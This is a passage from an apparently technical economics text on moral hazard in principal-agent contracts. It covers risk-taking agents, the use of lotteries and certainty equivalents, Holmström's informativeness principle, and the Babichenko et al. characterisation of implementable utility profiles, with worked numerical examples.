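
As the cutoff falls, the penalty grows rapidly, but the chance that a hard-working agent suffers it shrinks faster. Output below the cutoff is about 7 times as likely under action 1 as under action 2 when the cutoff is −1, and about 110 times as likely when it is −4. A lower cutoff therefore concentrates the penalty on agents who choose action 1, so the principal has to add less to the wage to compensate a hard-working agent for the risk.

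The agent's pay never becomes completely certain, but its cost approaches that of the flat wage he would get if his action were visible. There is no best contract in this case, because any contract can be improved by lowering the cutoff and making the penalty harsher.

The agent's possible loss of utility has to be unlimited, even if his loss of money is not. An agent with v(z) = √z and limited liability can lose only the utility of his usual wage, about 2 here, which is smaller than every penalty in the table. If utility is logarithmic and the agent has no other wealth, the principal does not need fines, because the agent's utility falls without limit as his pay approaches zero. Azevedo and Wolff therefore combine limited liability with some initial wealth, which limits how much utility the agent can lose.

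### Agents who add risk of their own

So far, the agent has influenced the signal only through his choice of work, but a fund manager or chief executive can often make results riskier as well. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) lets the agent see a preliminary output and then stake it on any fair gamble before the principal observes the result.

Suppose the principal pays 16 if final output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. An agent whose utility from pay z is v(z) = √z sees a preliminary output of 5, and can toss a fair coin to make final output either 10 or 0. The coin toss raises his average utility from 0 to 2 and costs the principal 8 on average. She could give him the same utility by paying him 4 for an output of 5.

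Barron and colleagues prove that for any contract that leads the agent to gamble, another contract deters him from gambling and is at least as profitable for the principal. This second contract makes his utility concave in output, so he never gains from a fair gamble.

The agent's pay remains random because output still depends on luck. His ability to gamble adds a restriction on the contract, which can raise the expected payment needed to motivate a given effort but cannot lower it. If the principal gives him only the utility he needs to accept, the certainty equivalent of his pay is fixed, so the risk premium also rises or stays the same.

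A fair gamble on the machine's lifetime x leaves the repairman's expected utility from pay unchanged because, although his pay s(x) is convex in x, his utility from it, 2√s(x) = x + 1/2, is linear.

The change is greater for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. If he could not gamble, the principal would want to pay him only after extremely high output, which is the best evidence of effort. To deter gambling, she instead gives him a fixed share of output, perhaps with a constant added or subtracted. His pay is still random but no longer depends on a few exceptional results.

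Bonatti and colleagues study a project in which the agent can speed up progress at the risk of a breakdown that ends the project. When the project is far from completion, the principal lets him take this risk and does not penalise breakdowns. Under some additional assumptions, she switches to the safe method once progress passes a threshold. From then on, she penalises breakdowns and rewards progress less, so his effort drops suddenly at the threshold.

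### If the parties can renegotiate

The principal must also be able to commit to the contract. In the running example, once the agent has done the work, the 16-or-0 contract costs her 8 on average but is worth only 4 to him. Both would gain if she replaced it with a certain payment of 5 before the signal appears. Stole points out that she has to rule out such offers in advance.

If the agent expected the offer, he would choose action 1, because the same payment would leave him with √5 − 1 instead of √5 − 2. The principal can get him to choose action 2 only by leaving him exposed to the risk even after it can no longer affect his choice.

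## Adding a lottery that has nothing to do with performance

The 16-or-0 contract exposes the agent to no more risk than the signal requires. The principal could add more, for example by tossing a coin after the high signal to choose between a large bonus and a small one. The toss is a pure lottery because its result doesn't depend on what the agent did.

### Replacing a lottery with its certainty equivalent

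If v is concave and the agent's utility is v(t) − c_a, a pure lottery never helps the principal. Suppose a contract pays a random amount T_j after signal j. Its average utility to the agent is u_j = E[v(T_j)]. Now replace the lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure payment t_j = v⁻¹(u_j). The agent's utility from any action b is

Σ f_j(b)u_j − c_b

both before and after the change, so he chooses the same action and is just as willing to take the job. The new payment lies between the smallest and largest prizes in the lottery, so it respects limited liability. By Jensen's inequality it is also no larger than E[T_j]. The principal therefore saves the risk premium of each lottery, weighted by the probability of the signal that triggers it.

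In the running example, the principal could replace the payment of 16 with a coin toss between 36 and 4. The agent's average utility after the high signal would still be (6 + 2)/2 = 4, so his incentives would not change. But the toss would cost her 20 on average, raising her expected payment from 8 to 10 and reducing her profit from 2 to zero.

The proof needs a lottery to have the same certainty equivalent whichever action the agent takes. The additive form guarantees this, but so do some others. Grossman and Hart assume more generally that the agent's preferences between income lotteries do not depend on his action. For example, work could multiply his utility from money by a constant instead of subtracting from it.

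Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *Randomization with Asymmetric Information*, prove the same result for an insurer who cannot see how careful a client is. The insurer could draw the premium and payout at random, either before the client chooses how much care to take (ex ante randomisation) or afterwards (ex post randomisation). With additive utility, the client's care depends only on the gap between average utility without an accident and average utility with one. The insurer can provide both averages most cheaply with fixed amounts, so it never gains from ex post randomisation.

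### When an extra signal is worth using

A coin toss is an extreme case of a signal that reveals nothing new. Holmström's 1979 paper covers all such signals. Suppose the principal already sees x and can also see y. He calls y noninformative if the joint density has the form

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)h(x, a)

so that, once x is known, the probabilities of y do not depend on the action. This is true of a coin toss, and also of an accountant's rough estimate of sales when the principal already has the exact figure. Holmström's Proposition 3 holds that a signal can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative.

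Holmström uses the replacement above to prove that a noninformative signal is worthless or, in his words, that "pure randomization does not pay". For each x, the principal swaps the payments that vary with y for their certainty equivalent.

The other half of the theorem is more surprising, because it implies that even a very noisy signal is worth using if it adds information about effort. If a contract ignores y, the principal can raise pay slightly when y is favourable and lower it slightly when y is unfavourable. The risk premium for a small gamble is roughly proportional to its variance, so halving the adjustment cuts the premium to about a quarter but only halves the effect on incentives. If the adjustment is small enough, the better incentives are therefore worth more than the added risk.

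Take the version of the running example in which action 1 costs the agent 1.5 and the principal pays 9 or 1. Suppose an inspector also files a report, which is good 55% of the time after action 2 and 50% of the time after action 1, independently of the first signal. The cheapest contract for action 2 is now:

| | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| High signal | 9.23 | 8.10 |
| Low signal | 1.71 | 0.53 |

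Although pay takes four values instead of two, the risk premium falls from 1 to about 0.95 because the principal can rely a little less on the first signal. This removes more risk than the report adds.

A better signal saves the owner more. Holmström extends the repairman example to a machine that can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. Suppose this part lasts 1/2 on average, the owner still wants effort of 1/2, and the repairman's average utility from pay is the same as before. If nobody can tell which part failed, the cheapest contract pays 4x² for a machine that lasts x. If they can tell, it pays x² when the repairman's own part failed and (x + 1/2)² when the other part did. Knowing which part failed cuts the risk premium from 1/4 to 1/8.

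Limited liability weakens this half of the theorem. Edmans, Gottlieb and Chaigneau point out in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that if the agent already gets nothing after some result, the principal cannot cut his pay further when an unfavourable signal comes with it. Suppose p = 3/8 in the running example and action 2 brings in 50, so that the principal wants it even though she has to pay 64 after the high signal and nothing after the low one. Suppose also that a report arrives only after the low signal, and is bad 50% of the time for action 2 and 55% for action 1. The report is informative, but a low signal with a good report is still evidence of action 1, so she pays nothing either way.

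The theorem also assumes that the first-order approach is valid. If the agent's main temptation is to stop working altogether, a signal that detects only small reductions in effort may be useless. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) gives an alternative condition that accounts for such large deviations. Neither problem affects the result about lotteries, because replacing the lottery with a sure payment leaves the agent's utility from every action unchanged.

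Random inspections are also consistent with this result. Holmström notes that a principal can save money by deciding at random whether to look at an informative signal. The agent's pay then depends partly on whether the principal looked, but the principal would look every time if inspections were free. Arnott and Stiglitz explain random tax audits in the same way.

### Rewards without a certainty equivalent

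Replacing the lottery requires a sure reward that is exactly as good. Money can always provide one, but other rewards may not. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2017), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, remark that it is not unusual for the best contract to need randomisation, and give a promotion as one example.

In this example, effort a is the probability of success and lowers the worker's utility by a²/2. Success earns the firm 1. Suppose a promotion is worth 1/2 to the worker and costs the firm 1, and the firm promotes successful workers with probability k. The worker then chooses a = k/2, and the firm's average profit is (k/2)(1 − k). Profit is highest, at 1/8, when the firm promotes half of its successful workers. Promoting all of them would leave no profit, because each promotion costs as much as a success earns. The firm uses a lottery even though utility is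 additive here, because a promotion can't be divided.

In a second version, the firm can also pay cash, and a promotion doubles the worker's utility from an amount m of cash, from √m to 2√m. Kadan and colleagues show that the firm should then equalise the marginal utility of cash across the two outcomes of the lottery, so a promoted worker gets four times the cash bonus of one who succeeded but was not promoted.

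Lotteries can also help when utility is not concave. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) simplifies problems in which the principal is not risk-neutral by measuring payments in units of her disutility. The agent's utility then has to be concave in these units. Suppose he has utility √z, but a payment of z causes her a disutility of w = z^(1/3). His utility is then w^(3/2), which is convex, so she would rather offer him a gamble than a sure payment, even though he is risk-averse about money.

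### When risk aversion depends on the action

A more basic exception arises when the agent's action changes his attitude to risk. Suppose pay of t gives him utility t − 1 if he works and √t if he shirks. The principal sees no signal, so she has to pay him the same way in both cases.

With a sure payment t, he works only if t − 1 ≥ √t, which requires √t to be at least (1 + √5)/2. The lowest sure payment that gets him to work is therefore about 2.618. Suppose instead that she tosses a fair coin and pays him 4 or nothing. Working gives him 2 − 1 = 1 on average, and shirking gives him (2 + 0)/2 = 1. He is indifferent, so he works, and she pays only 2 on average.

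The certainty-equivalent proof fails because no single payment can replace this toss, which is worth a sure 2 to the agent if he works but only a sure 1 if he shirks. The risk does not make the agent worse off if he works, but it makes shirking less attractive.

Longer odds make this difference larger. If the prize is H and he wins it with probability k, he works if kH − 1 ≥ k√H. The expected payment kH must then be at least √H/(√H − 1):

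| Prize | Probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.618 | 1 | 2.618 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1/12 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1/90 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1/9,900 | 1.01 |

The cost approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent works only if E[t] − 1 is at least E[√t]. Since E[√t] is positive whenever he has any chance of being paid, E[t] must exceed 1.

This agent is unusual because extra money is worth more to him if he works, at least once his pay exceeds 1/4. A high enough sure payment therefore motivates him even though nobody checks what he does. But the example isolates the effect of the lottery, because there is no signal of performance on which to base his pay.

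Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, found the general principle: a random scheme is efficient if risk encourages the right action strongly enough relative to the parties' aversion to it. Arnott and Stiglitz express this through derivatives. Let U(y, e) be the client's utility after an accident, with income y and care e, and use subscripts for derivatives. A small lottery over the payout, with the premium fixed and the client compensated for the risk, increases care only if

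U_eyy − U_ey U_yy/U_y > 0

Dividing by U_y turns the left side into the rate at which U_yy/U_y rises with care, so the condition means that the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −U_yy/U_y, falls as the client takes more care. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the insurer must also gain more from the extra care than it pays in compensation.

They also prove that ex post randomisation is undesirable if U_eyy is zero or negative both with and without an accident, meaning that more care never makes the utility function less curved. With additive utility, U_eyy is zero, so their earlier result is a special case. They see no natural theoretical restriction on the sign of this third derivative, which leaves open how often such lotteries would be useful.

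Arnott and Stiglitz show that when a lottery is useful, the insurer never needs to include more than three policies in it. Once the policies and the client's care are fixed, the probabilities have to satisfy three linear equations: they must add up to 1, give the client the required utility and make the intended level of care optimal. Three probabilities are enough to satisfy these equations.

Gjesdal also found that if risk preferences depend on the action, better information can be worth less to the principal. David Blackwell had ranked one signal above another if adding noise to the first produces the second. With additive utility, a principal never prefers the noisier of two signals ranked this way. In the example above, however, a signal that is only a coin toss lowers the principal's cost from 2.618 to 2 if she can attach only one payment to each value of the signal.

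### Tossing the coin before the agent acts

*Ex Ante Randomization in Agency Models* (Kwon, Fellingham and Newman, 1984) shows that a lottery over contracts can help even with additive, concave utility, provided the agent learns the result before he chooses his action. His action can then depend on the result, so the principal cannot replace the lottery with a certainty equivalent and expect the same behaviour.

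In a variation on the running example, action 1 brings in 6, action 2 brings in 14, and the agent has an outside offer worth 0.5 in utility, which he loses when he signs. The signal still has q = 1/2 and p = 1/4. If the principal wants action 1, she pays a flat 2.25 and keeps 3.75. If she wants action 2, she pays 20.25 after the high signal and 0.25 after the low one, an average of 10.25, and again keeps 3.75.

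Instead, she can offer to toss a fair coin as soon as he has signed:

| Toss | Contract | Agent's action | Principal's utility | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4 after either signal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails | 16 or 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | | | 4 | 0.5 |

The agent is as well off as with his outside offer, and the principal gains 0.25. Both contracts give the agent an average utility from money of 2, but his work is easier on heads. The principal gives him all of his extra utility on heads because he needs less pay to do the easier work, and an extra unit of utility costs less when pay is low.

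The agent has to accept before the toss. If he could see the result first, he would take his outside offer on tails. In the original running example, his alternative is to do nothing, which he can still choose after the toss, so each contract has to be acceptable by itself. The principal can then do no better than offer the more profitable one for certain.

Arnott and Stiglitz show when a lottery helps in general by graphing the agent's highest attainable utility against the principal's profit, using only contracts without lotteries. An ex ante lottery between two contracts can reach any point on the straight line between them. If the graph is concave, this line never rises above the graph, so a lottery is pointless. If the graph is convex around the profit the principal would otherwise make, a lottery helps, and two contracts are enough. In the example, the graph has a convex kink at a profit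 of 3.75, where the best action changes.

Without a hidden action, diminishing marginal utility normally makes the graph concave. But in insurance, a higher profit usually means less cover, which makes the client more careful. If care rises more when profit increases than it falls when profit decreases, the graph can become convex, even though the client chooses from a smooth range of efforts. Whether this happens depends on tastes and on the third derivative of the accident probability.

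Whether a lottery helps also depends on how effort enters the agent's utility. *Preference representation and randomization in principal-agent contracts* (Arya, Young and Fellingham, 1993) studies agents with constant absolute risk aversion, whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with their wealth. The best contract often includes an ex ante lottery if the disutility of effort is additive, but never does if effort multiplies the utility from money. In the multiplicative case, if the agent's outside offer improves, the principal must add the same sum to every payment, which leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. She therefore has no reason to randomize between a generous contract for one action and a harsh contract for another.

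### Lotteries that guarantee a best contract

Lotteries also have a purely mathematical use. In the example with utilities t − 1 and √t, the principal has no best contract, because she can always lower her cost by offering a larger prize with a smaller probability. Mirrlees's penalties for normally distributed output also leave her without a best contract. Grossman and Hart's method avoids this problem if the signal has finitely many values, each with positive probability under every action. For a continuous signal, Holmström had to limit both the size of payments and how much they could vary with output. Kadan and colleagues object that a contract outside such limits might be better.

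They prove instead that a best contract exists if the principal can use lotteries and a few other conditions hold. The agent's utility and the principal's losses must have a lower limit, which rules out Mirrlees's penalties. The probabilities of the signals must satisfy a continuity condition as the action changes. If the agent's utility can grow without limit, utility per unit of cost must go to zero as utility grows.

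The last condition, that v(z)/z goes to zero as z grows, prevents very large, very unlikely prizes from providing incentives that disappear in the limit. A contract that pays n with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing always costs 1 on average, but as n grows it approaches a contract that pays nothing. For an agent with v(z) = √z, the average utility of the prize is 1/√n, which also goes to zero, so his incentives do not change suddenly in the limit. But if the agent who gets t − 1 from working and √t from shirking wins n with probability 2/n, working gives him 1 on average and shirking gives him 2/√n, so he works whenever n is at least 4. The limiting contract again pays nothing, and under it he would shirk. The condition, which Babichenko and colleagues also assume, excludes this case.

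The proof requires lotteries because a sequence of contracts without them may approach one that has them. Kadan and colleagues illustrate this with a bidder whose bid depends on whether the nth decimal of his valuation is odd or even. A contract can do the same with a signal between 0 and 1, paying 4 if the nth decimal is even and nothing if it is odd. As n grows, the payment for most signals keeps switching between 4 and 0. But the digit becomes almost independent of the action, so the contract works more and more like a fair coin toss between 4 and 0, which is the sequence's limit if the principal may use lotteries.

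The best contract might not contain a lottery. With additive, concave utility and money as the reward, the principal can replace any lottery with its certainty equivalent, so the proof also shows that a best contract with sure payments exists. Kadan and colleagues have another way to remove lotteries that does not need concave utility. If the agent has finitely many actions, the set of rewards is compact and no single signal value has positive probability, the principal can use irrelevant details of the signal to replace the lottery, dividing up the signals so that a contract without lotteries gives both parties exactly the same utilities from every action.

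In *Randomisation with moral hazard*, Kršek and Possamaï (2023) use randomisation to prove that optimal contracts exist when the agent acts continuously over a fixed period.

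## Which utility profiles an optimal contract can produce

So far the principal has taken the signal as given. With a different signal she would offer a different contract, and both parties' utilities could change. In the running example she keeps 6 if q = 1 and p = 1/2, but only 2 if q = 1/2 and p = 1/4, and the agent gets 0 in both cases. Babichenko and colleagues ask which utility profiles can arise if the information structure can be any table of probabilities and the principal then picks her best contract under limited liability.

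A profile is implementable if, under at least one information structure, the principal would choose a contract that produces it. Suppose q = 1 and p = 1/2. If she paid 9 after the high signal and nothing after the low one, the agent would choose action 2 and the profile would be (1, 1). She would never offer this contract, because she can get action 2 for 4. If p rises to 2/3, the signal becomes less informative and the required gap in utility rises from 2 to 3. The least she can pay after the high signal to get action 2 is then 9, so she would choose that contract, which makes (1, 1) implementable.

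In 2015, Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris studied a similar question about a monopolist who knows something about her customers and can charge them different prices. Depending on what she knows, the gains from trade can be split in any way that gives her at least what she would earn by charging everyone the same price and leaves customers no worse off than if they bought nothing. Babichenko and colleagues note that their result has the same form, in that each side has a simple lower limit and every feasible profile above those limits is possible. One difference is that the agent chooses his action after reading a contract the principal wrote to take the signal into account, whereas customers' tastes do not depend on what the seller learns.

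### A risk-neutral agent

If v(z) = z, each action produces only profiles on a line, where x + y = r_a − c_a. Babichenko and colleagues prove that a profile on one of these lines is implementable if and only if

x ≥ max{r_1 − c_1, 0} and y ≥ 0

Neither party can get less than these limits, whatever the signal. The agent can do nothing and get 0, and the principal can offer no pay and get 0. The principal can also pay c_1 after every signal. The agent then takes action 1 whatever the probabilities in the table, and the principal keeps r_1 − c_1.

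It takes more work to show that every profile within the limits arises under some signal. Suppose the agent is to take action a for an expected payment of s. Babichenko and colleagues let action a, and every action that costs more, produce the high signal for certain. All the other actions produce it with probability

p = 1 − (c_a − c_1)/s

The principal's best contract then pays s after the high signal and nothing after the low one. Action a gives the agent s − c_a. Action 1 gives him ps − c_1, which is the same amount, so he breaks the tie in her favour and takes action a.

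She cannot get action a for less. The agent prefers it to action 1 only if

(1 − p)(t_H − t_L) ≥ c_a − c_1

Since 1 − p = (c_a − c_1)/s, this means t_H must be at least s + t_L, and t_L cannot be negative. If the principal settles for action 1 instead, she gets at most r_1 − c_1, which is no more than r_a − s for any profile within the limits.

In the running example with a risk-neutral agent, the formula gives p = 1 − 1/s:

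| p, with q = 1 | Sure payment s | Principal's utility | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8/9 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

As p rises, an agent who takes action 1 is more likely to get paid anyway, so the principal has to offer a larger payment to get him to take action 2. The larger payment raises his utility by exactly as much as it lowers hers. If p goes above 8/9, she would have to pay more than 9 to get action 2, so she switches to a flat payment of 1 for action 1, and the agent's utility drops from 7 to 0. The implementable profiles are the line from (8, 0) to (1, 7) under action 2 and the single point (1, 0) under action 1.

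An agent who does what the principal wants gets a sure payment in each of these contracts. Other signals would make his pay random without changing the profile. For example, if q = 1/2 and p = 2/5, the principal pays 10 or nothing, and the profile is (5, 3), the same as with a sure payment of 5. Someone who knew the action and both utilities could not tell which contract was used.

### A risk-averse agent

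The result for a risk-averse agent assumes, as before, that v(z)/z goes to zero as z grows. Let F consist of the sets F_a for all actions other than 0, together with the profile (0, 0). Babichenko and colleagues prove that a profile (x, y) in F is implementable if and only if

x ≥ max{r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), 0} and y ≥ 0

The limits change only in the flat payment for the lowest-cost action, which is now v⁻¹(c_1) instead of c_1. But F now consists of regions instead of lines, so many more profiles are implementable.

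The result has remained in the paper through its revisions. A 2024 conference abstract by Babichenko and colleagues describes the same kind of thresholds for both types of agent, and Lin and Zhang restate the two theorems from the 2024 version with identical bounds. The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published Babichenko and colleagues' paper in 2026.

The principal's lowest possible payoff is the one she gets from an uninformative signal. If every action leads to the same signal probabilities, the agent's pay does not depend on which work he does, so he does the easiest work or none. The principal then offers a flat payment of v⁻¹(c_1) if that is profitable and nothing if it is not. A better signal cannot lower her payoff, because she can ignore it.

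The theorem also shows which actions can arise. Action a is implementable if and only if

r_a − v⁻¹(c_a) ≥ max{r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), 0}

The left side is what the principal would keep if she could see the action and pay a flat sum for it. If this is less than she can secure with an uninformative signal, no signal will lead her to ask for action a. Otherwise, her expected payment for the action can be any amount from v⁻¹(c_a) to r_a − max{r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), 0}.

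For action 2 in the running example, the expected payment can therefore be anything from 4 to 9. The lower end depends on how burdensome the work is, and the upper end on how much the principal can earn without it. The next table varies the income from action 1 and keeps everything else the same:

| Income from action 1 | Principal's lower limit | Expected pay for action 2 | Agent's highest possible utility |
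|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 to 10 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 to 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.45 |

In the first row, action 1 brings in less than the flat payment of 1 that it requires, so the principal's alternative is to offer no contract. In the last row, she can keep 4 from the easy work, so she will not pay more than 6 on average for the hard work. The agent thus loses his chance of high pay when his easiest work becomes more valuable to her, even if he never does that work.

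### From a profile to a signal

Babichenko and colleagues prove that the limits are sufficient by constructing a signal for each profile. As before, the signal has two values, and the principal pays nothing after the low one. But an agent who takes the wanted action may now produce the low signal, so the construction has three unknowns: the payment z after the high signal, the probability q of the high signal under action a, and its probability p under action 1.

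Three requirements determine them. The principal's expected payment must leave her with x, so

qz = r_a − x

The agent's average utility from pay must cover the cost of his work and leave him y:

qv(z) = y + c_a

He must also be indifferent between action a and action 1, which means

pv(z) = y + c_1

If he strictly preferred action a, the principal could lower z slightly and still get it.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives an equation for z alone:

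v(z)/z = (y + c_a)/(r_a − x)

The other two values follow:

q = (r_a − x)/z and p = q(y + c_1)/(y + c_a)

On a graph of v, the ratio v(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (z, v(z)). Since v is concave, this slope falls as z rises, from the slope of v at the origin towards zero. The expected payment and the required utility give the point (r_a − x, y + c_a), and the line from the origin through this point meets the curve again at z. Paying z with some probability and otherwise nothing gives a point on this line, and q is the probability that gives the required point, which lies a fraction q of the way from the origin to (z, v(z)).

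The marked point is on or below the curve, because (x, y) belongs to F_a and so y + c_a ≤ v(r_a − x). The line therefore meets the curve at the marked point or beyond it, so z ≥ r_a − x and q ≤ 1. Since action 1 costs no more than action a, p ≤ q, and both are valid probabilities. If the marked point is on the curve, z equals the expected payment and q = 1, so the agent's pay is certain.

The construction requires v(z)/z to go to zero. If the agent has v(z) = z + √z, a line through the origin with a slope of 1 or less meets the curve only at the origin. F_2 would then contain the profile (5, 0), for example, but no signal could produce it, because an average payment of 5 would leave the agent at least 3 after the cost of the work.

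### Why the principal offers this contract

The three equations ensure that paying z or nothing produces the target profile. The proof must also show that no other contract using this signal gives the principal a higher payoff.

The table has only two different rows, (q, 1 − q) for action a and all costlier actions, and (p, 1 − p) for the rest. Two actions with the same row lead to the same pay on average, so the agent considers only the cheaper one, as Lin and Zhang explain. This leaves action a, action 1 and doing nothing.

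The principal gets 0 if she wants the agent to do nothing, and at most r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1) if she wants action 1. For a profile within the limits, neither amount exceeds x.

Suppose she wants action a. The gap in utility between the two payments must be at least (c_a − c_1)/(q − p). With the chosen probabilities,

q − p = q(c_a − c_1)/(y + c_a)

so the required gap is (y + c_a)/q, which is v(z). The incentive constraint therefore becomes

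v(t_H) ≥ v(z) + v(t_L)

Limited liability makes t_L at least 0, so t_H must be at least z, and the expected payment must be at least qz. Setting t_H = z and t_L = 0 costs exactly this much. Any other contract that gets action a costs more.

The agent is indifferent between action a and action 1 under this contract, so he takes the one the principal prefers, which is action a. If he took action 1, his average utility from pay would be y + c_1, and by Jensen's inequality the principal's expected payment would be at least v⁻¹(c_1). She would keep at most r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), which is no more than x.

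Babichenko and colleagues give a slightly longer proof that also explains where the agent's utility comes from. They show that any contract satisfying the incentive constraint gives him at least v(t_L) + y. When y is positive, the constraint alone makes the contract better for him than doing nothing, and the principal cannot take this surplus away because t_L is already as low as the law allows. In more complicated contracts too, if the agent's utility is above 0 and every signal brings him some pay, she can pay him less by reducing his utility after each signal by the same small amount, which does not change his choice. So whenever her best contract leaves him better off than doing nothing, at least one signal must pay nothing.

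If x equals r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), a flat payment for action 1 gives the principal as much as the contract for action 2, which pays z or nothing. In the running example with target (1, 1), she keeps 1 under either contract, but the agent gets 1 from the contract for action 2 and 0 from the flat payment. The equilibrium therefore doesn't determine a unique profile on this edge of the region, although Babichenko and colleagues write that it does. The theorem holds there if a profile counts as implementable when one of the principal's best contracts produces it. For any larger x, she strictly prefers the contract for action 2.

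### A worked example

Suppose the target in the running example is x = 2 and y = 0.5. The profile belongs to F_2, since a sure payment of 8 would give the agent √8 − 2, or about 0.83. The expected payment must be 10 − 2 = 8, and the agent's average utility from it must be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. For v(z) = √z, the ratio v(z)/z is 1/√z, so

1/√z = 2.5/8 = 0.3125

This gives √z = 3.2 and z = 10.24. The probabilities are

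q = 8/10.24 = 0.78125 and p = 0.78125 × 1.5/2.5 = 0.46875

The agent's average utility from pay is 0.78125 × 3.2 = 2.5 under action 2 and 0.46875 × 3.2 = 1.5 under action 1. Subtracting the costs of 2 and 1 leaves him with 0.5 either way. If he took action 1, the principal would pay 4.8 on average for work that brings in 2, so the tie-breaking rule matters a great deal to her.

For this utility function, q = (y + 2)²/(10 − x), where the numerator is the certainty equivalent of the agent's pay and the denominator is the average pay. The chance that good work goes unpaid, 1 − q, therefore equals the risk premium as a share of average pay. In this example, the certainty equivalent is 6.25 and average pay is 8, so the risk premium is 1.75, or about 22% of average pay.

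The same formulas give a signal for every implementable profile of action 2:

| Profile (x, y) | Expected pay | Payment after high signal | q | p | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8 | 10.24 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.75 |
| (2, 0.83) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 9 | 20.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 5 |
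| (1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

The implementable region is a triangle with one curved side. Its corners are (6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the curved side is the frontier of action 2 between (6, 0) and (1, 1). The contract that pays 16 or 0 is on the bottom edge, where the agent gains nothing from the job.

In the three rows with x = 2, the principal pays 8 on average, which is 4 more than if she could see the action. At y = 0, the whole of this extra 4 is a risk premium. At y = 0.83 there is no risk, and the agent receives the extra 4 as a rent. At y = 0.5, the certainty equivalent is 2.25 above the 4 he needs to accept, so the rent is 2.25 and the risk premium is 1.75. In general,

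E[t] − v⁻¹(c_a) = (CE − v⁻¹(c_a)) + π

The principal's utility determines how much extra pay the hidden action costs her, and the agent's utility determines how much of that extra pay he gets as rent. A risk-neutral agent needs no risk premium, so all of the extra pay is rent and the profile stays on the line.

Other signals can sometimes produce the same profile as the constructed one. In an earlier example with q = 1/2 and p = 0, the principal paid 9 or 1. The average payment was 5 and the agent got 0, so the profile was (5, 0). The construction produces the same profile with payments of 6.25 or 0. The action and the profile determine the average payment and the risk premium (1 in both cases), but not the individual payments.

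### With a third action

More actions create more regions, but two signals are still enough. Suppose the agent can also take action 3, which brings in 24 and lowers his utility by 4. If the principal could see his action, she would pay a flat 16 for it and keep 8, more than the 6 she would keep from action 2. Actions 2 and 3 are both implementable because 6 and 8 are above her lower limit of 1.

Action 2 remains possible because the constructed table gives action 3 the same row. Since action 3 costs the agent more and brings him the same pay, no contract can get him to take it. If the target is action 3, the table instead gives action 2 the same row as action 1, so no contract can get him to take action 2. The construction thus works mainly by removing the principal's other options. She offers the intended contract because the signal is too coarse for her to induce an action she would prefer.

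The frontiers of actions 2 and 3 cross at (3.75, 0.5), where the principal pays a sure 6.25 for action 2 or a sure 20.25 for action 3. To the right of this point, action 3 gives the agent more for the same x, and to the left, action 2 does. Making the agent better off requires higher pay, at which extra money adds less to his utility, so compensating him for harder work costs more. For a risk-neutral agent, the frontiers are parallel lines and never cross.

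Lin and Zhang point out that the set of implementable profiles is not convex, so the midpoint of two implementable profiles may not be implementable. In this example, (1, 1) and (8, 0) are implementable, but their midpoint, (4.5, 0.5), is not. If the principal keeps 4.5, the agent can get at most 0.35 from action 2 and 0.42 from action 3.

Many models of moral hazard assume that a costlier action is at least as likely to produce the high signal as a less costly one. The constructed signal also has this property, however many actions there are. Babichenko and colleagues conclude that restricting attention to such signals does not rule out any profile. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) also finds that two signals are enough when the agent chooses what the principal observes.

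### When pay has to be random

For a given action and strictly concave v, the agent's pay is certain if the utility profile is on the action's frontier and random if the profile is below it. This follows from Jensen's inequality alone, so it holds for any number of signals and any contract.

Concave utility forces random transfers in the sense that it makes new profiles possible, and only random pay can produce them. In the running example, among the profiles where the agent takes action 2, these are the ones below the curve from (6, 0) to (1, 1). Every profile on the curve can be implemented with q = 1 and a sure payment, so a risk-averse agent with a hidden action can have certain pay at every level of expected pay from 4 to 9.

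Below the frontier, the randomness in pay must come from the signal. A pure lottery could also lower the agent's utility to any of these levels, but the principal would not offer one because she could pay its certainty equivalent instead and save the risk premium. She accepts the risk in the contract that pays 10.24 or nothing because any safer contract would either fail to induce the agent to take action 2 or cost her more.

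If the action is unknown, a profile below one action's frontier may lie on another's, as (1, 0) does, and then non-random pay can produce it too. But each frontier is a curve, and a finite number of curves cannot fill a region. With a finite list of actions, almost every point in the implementable triangle therefore requires random pay, whichever action produces it.

This last conclusion can fail with a continuous range of actions. Suppose the agent can do work with any cost c from 1 to 2, and that it brings in 8c − 6. The ends of this range are actions 1 and 2 of the running example. The principal can then reach (2, 0) by paying either 16 or nothing for the hardest work, or by paying a sure 1.37 for work that costs the agent 1.17 and brings in 3.37. The second contract is optimal for her if all work at least this hard always produces the high signal and easier work produces it with a probability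 of about 0.85. The frontiers for the different actions together cover the whole triangle, so non-random pay can produce every profile in it. But because of concavity, reaching a profile below a particular action's frontier with that action still requires random pay.

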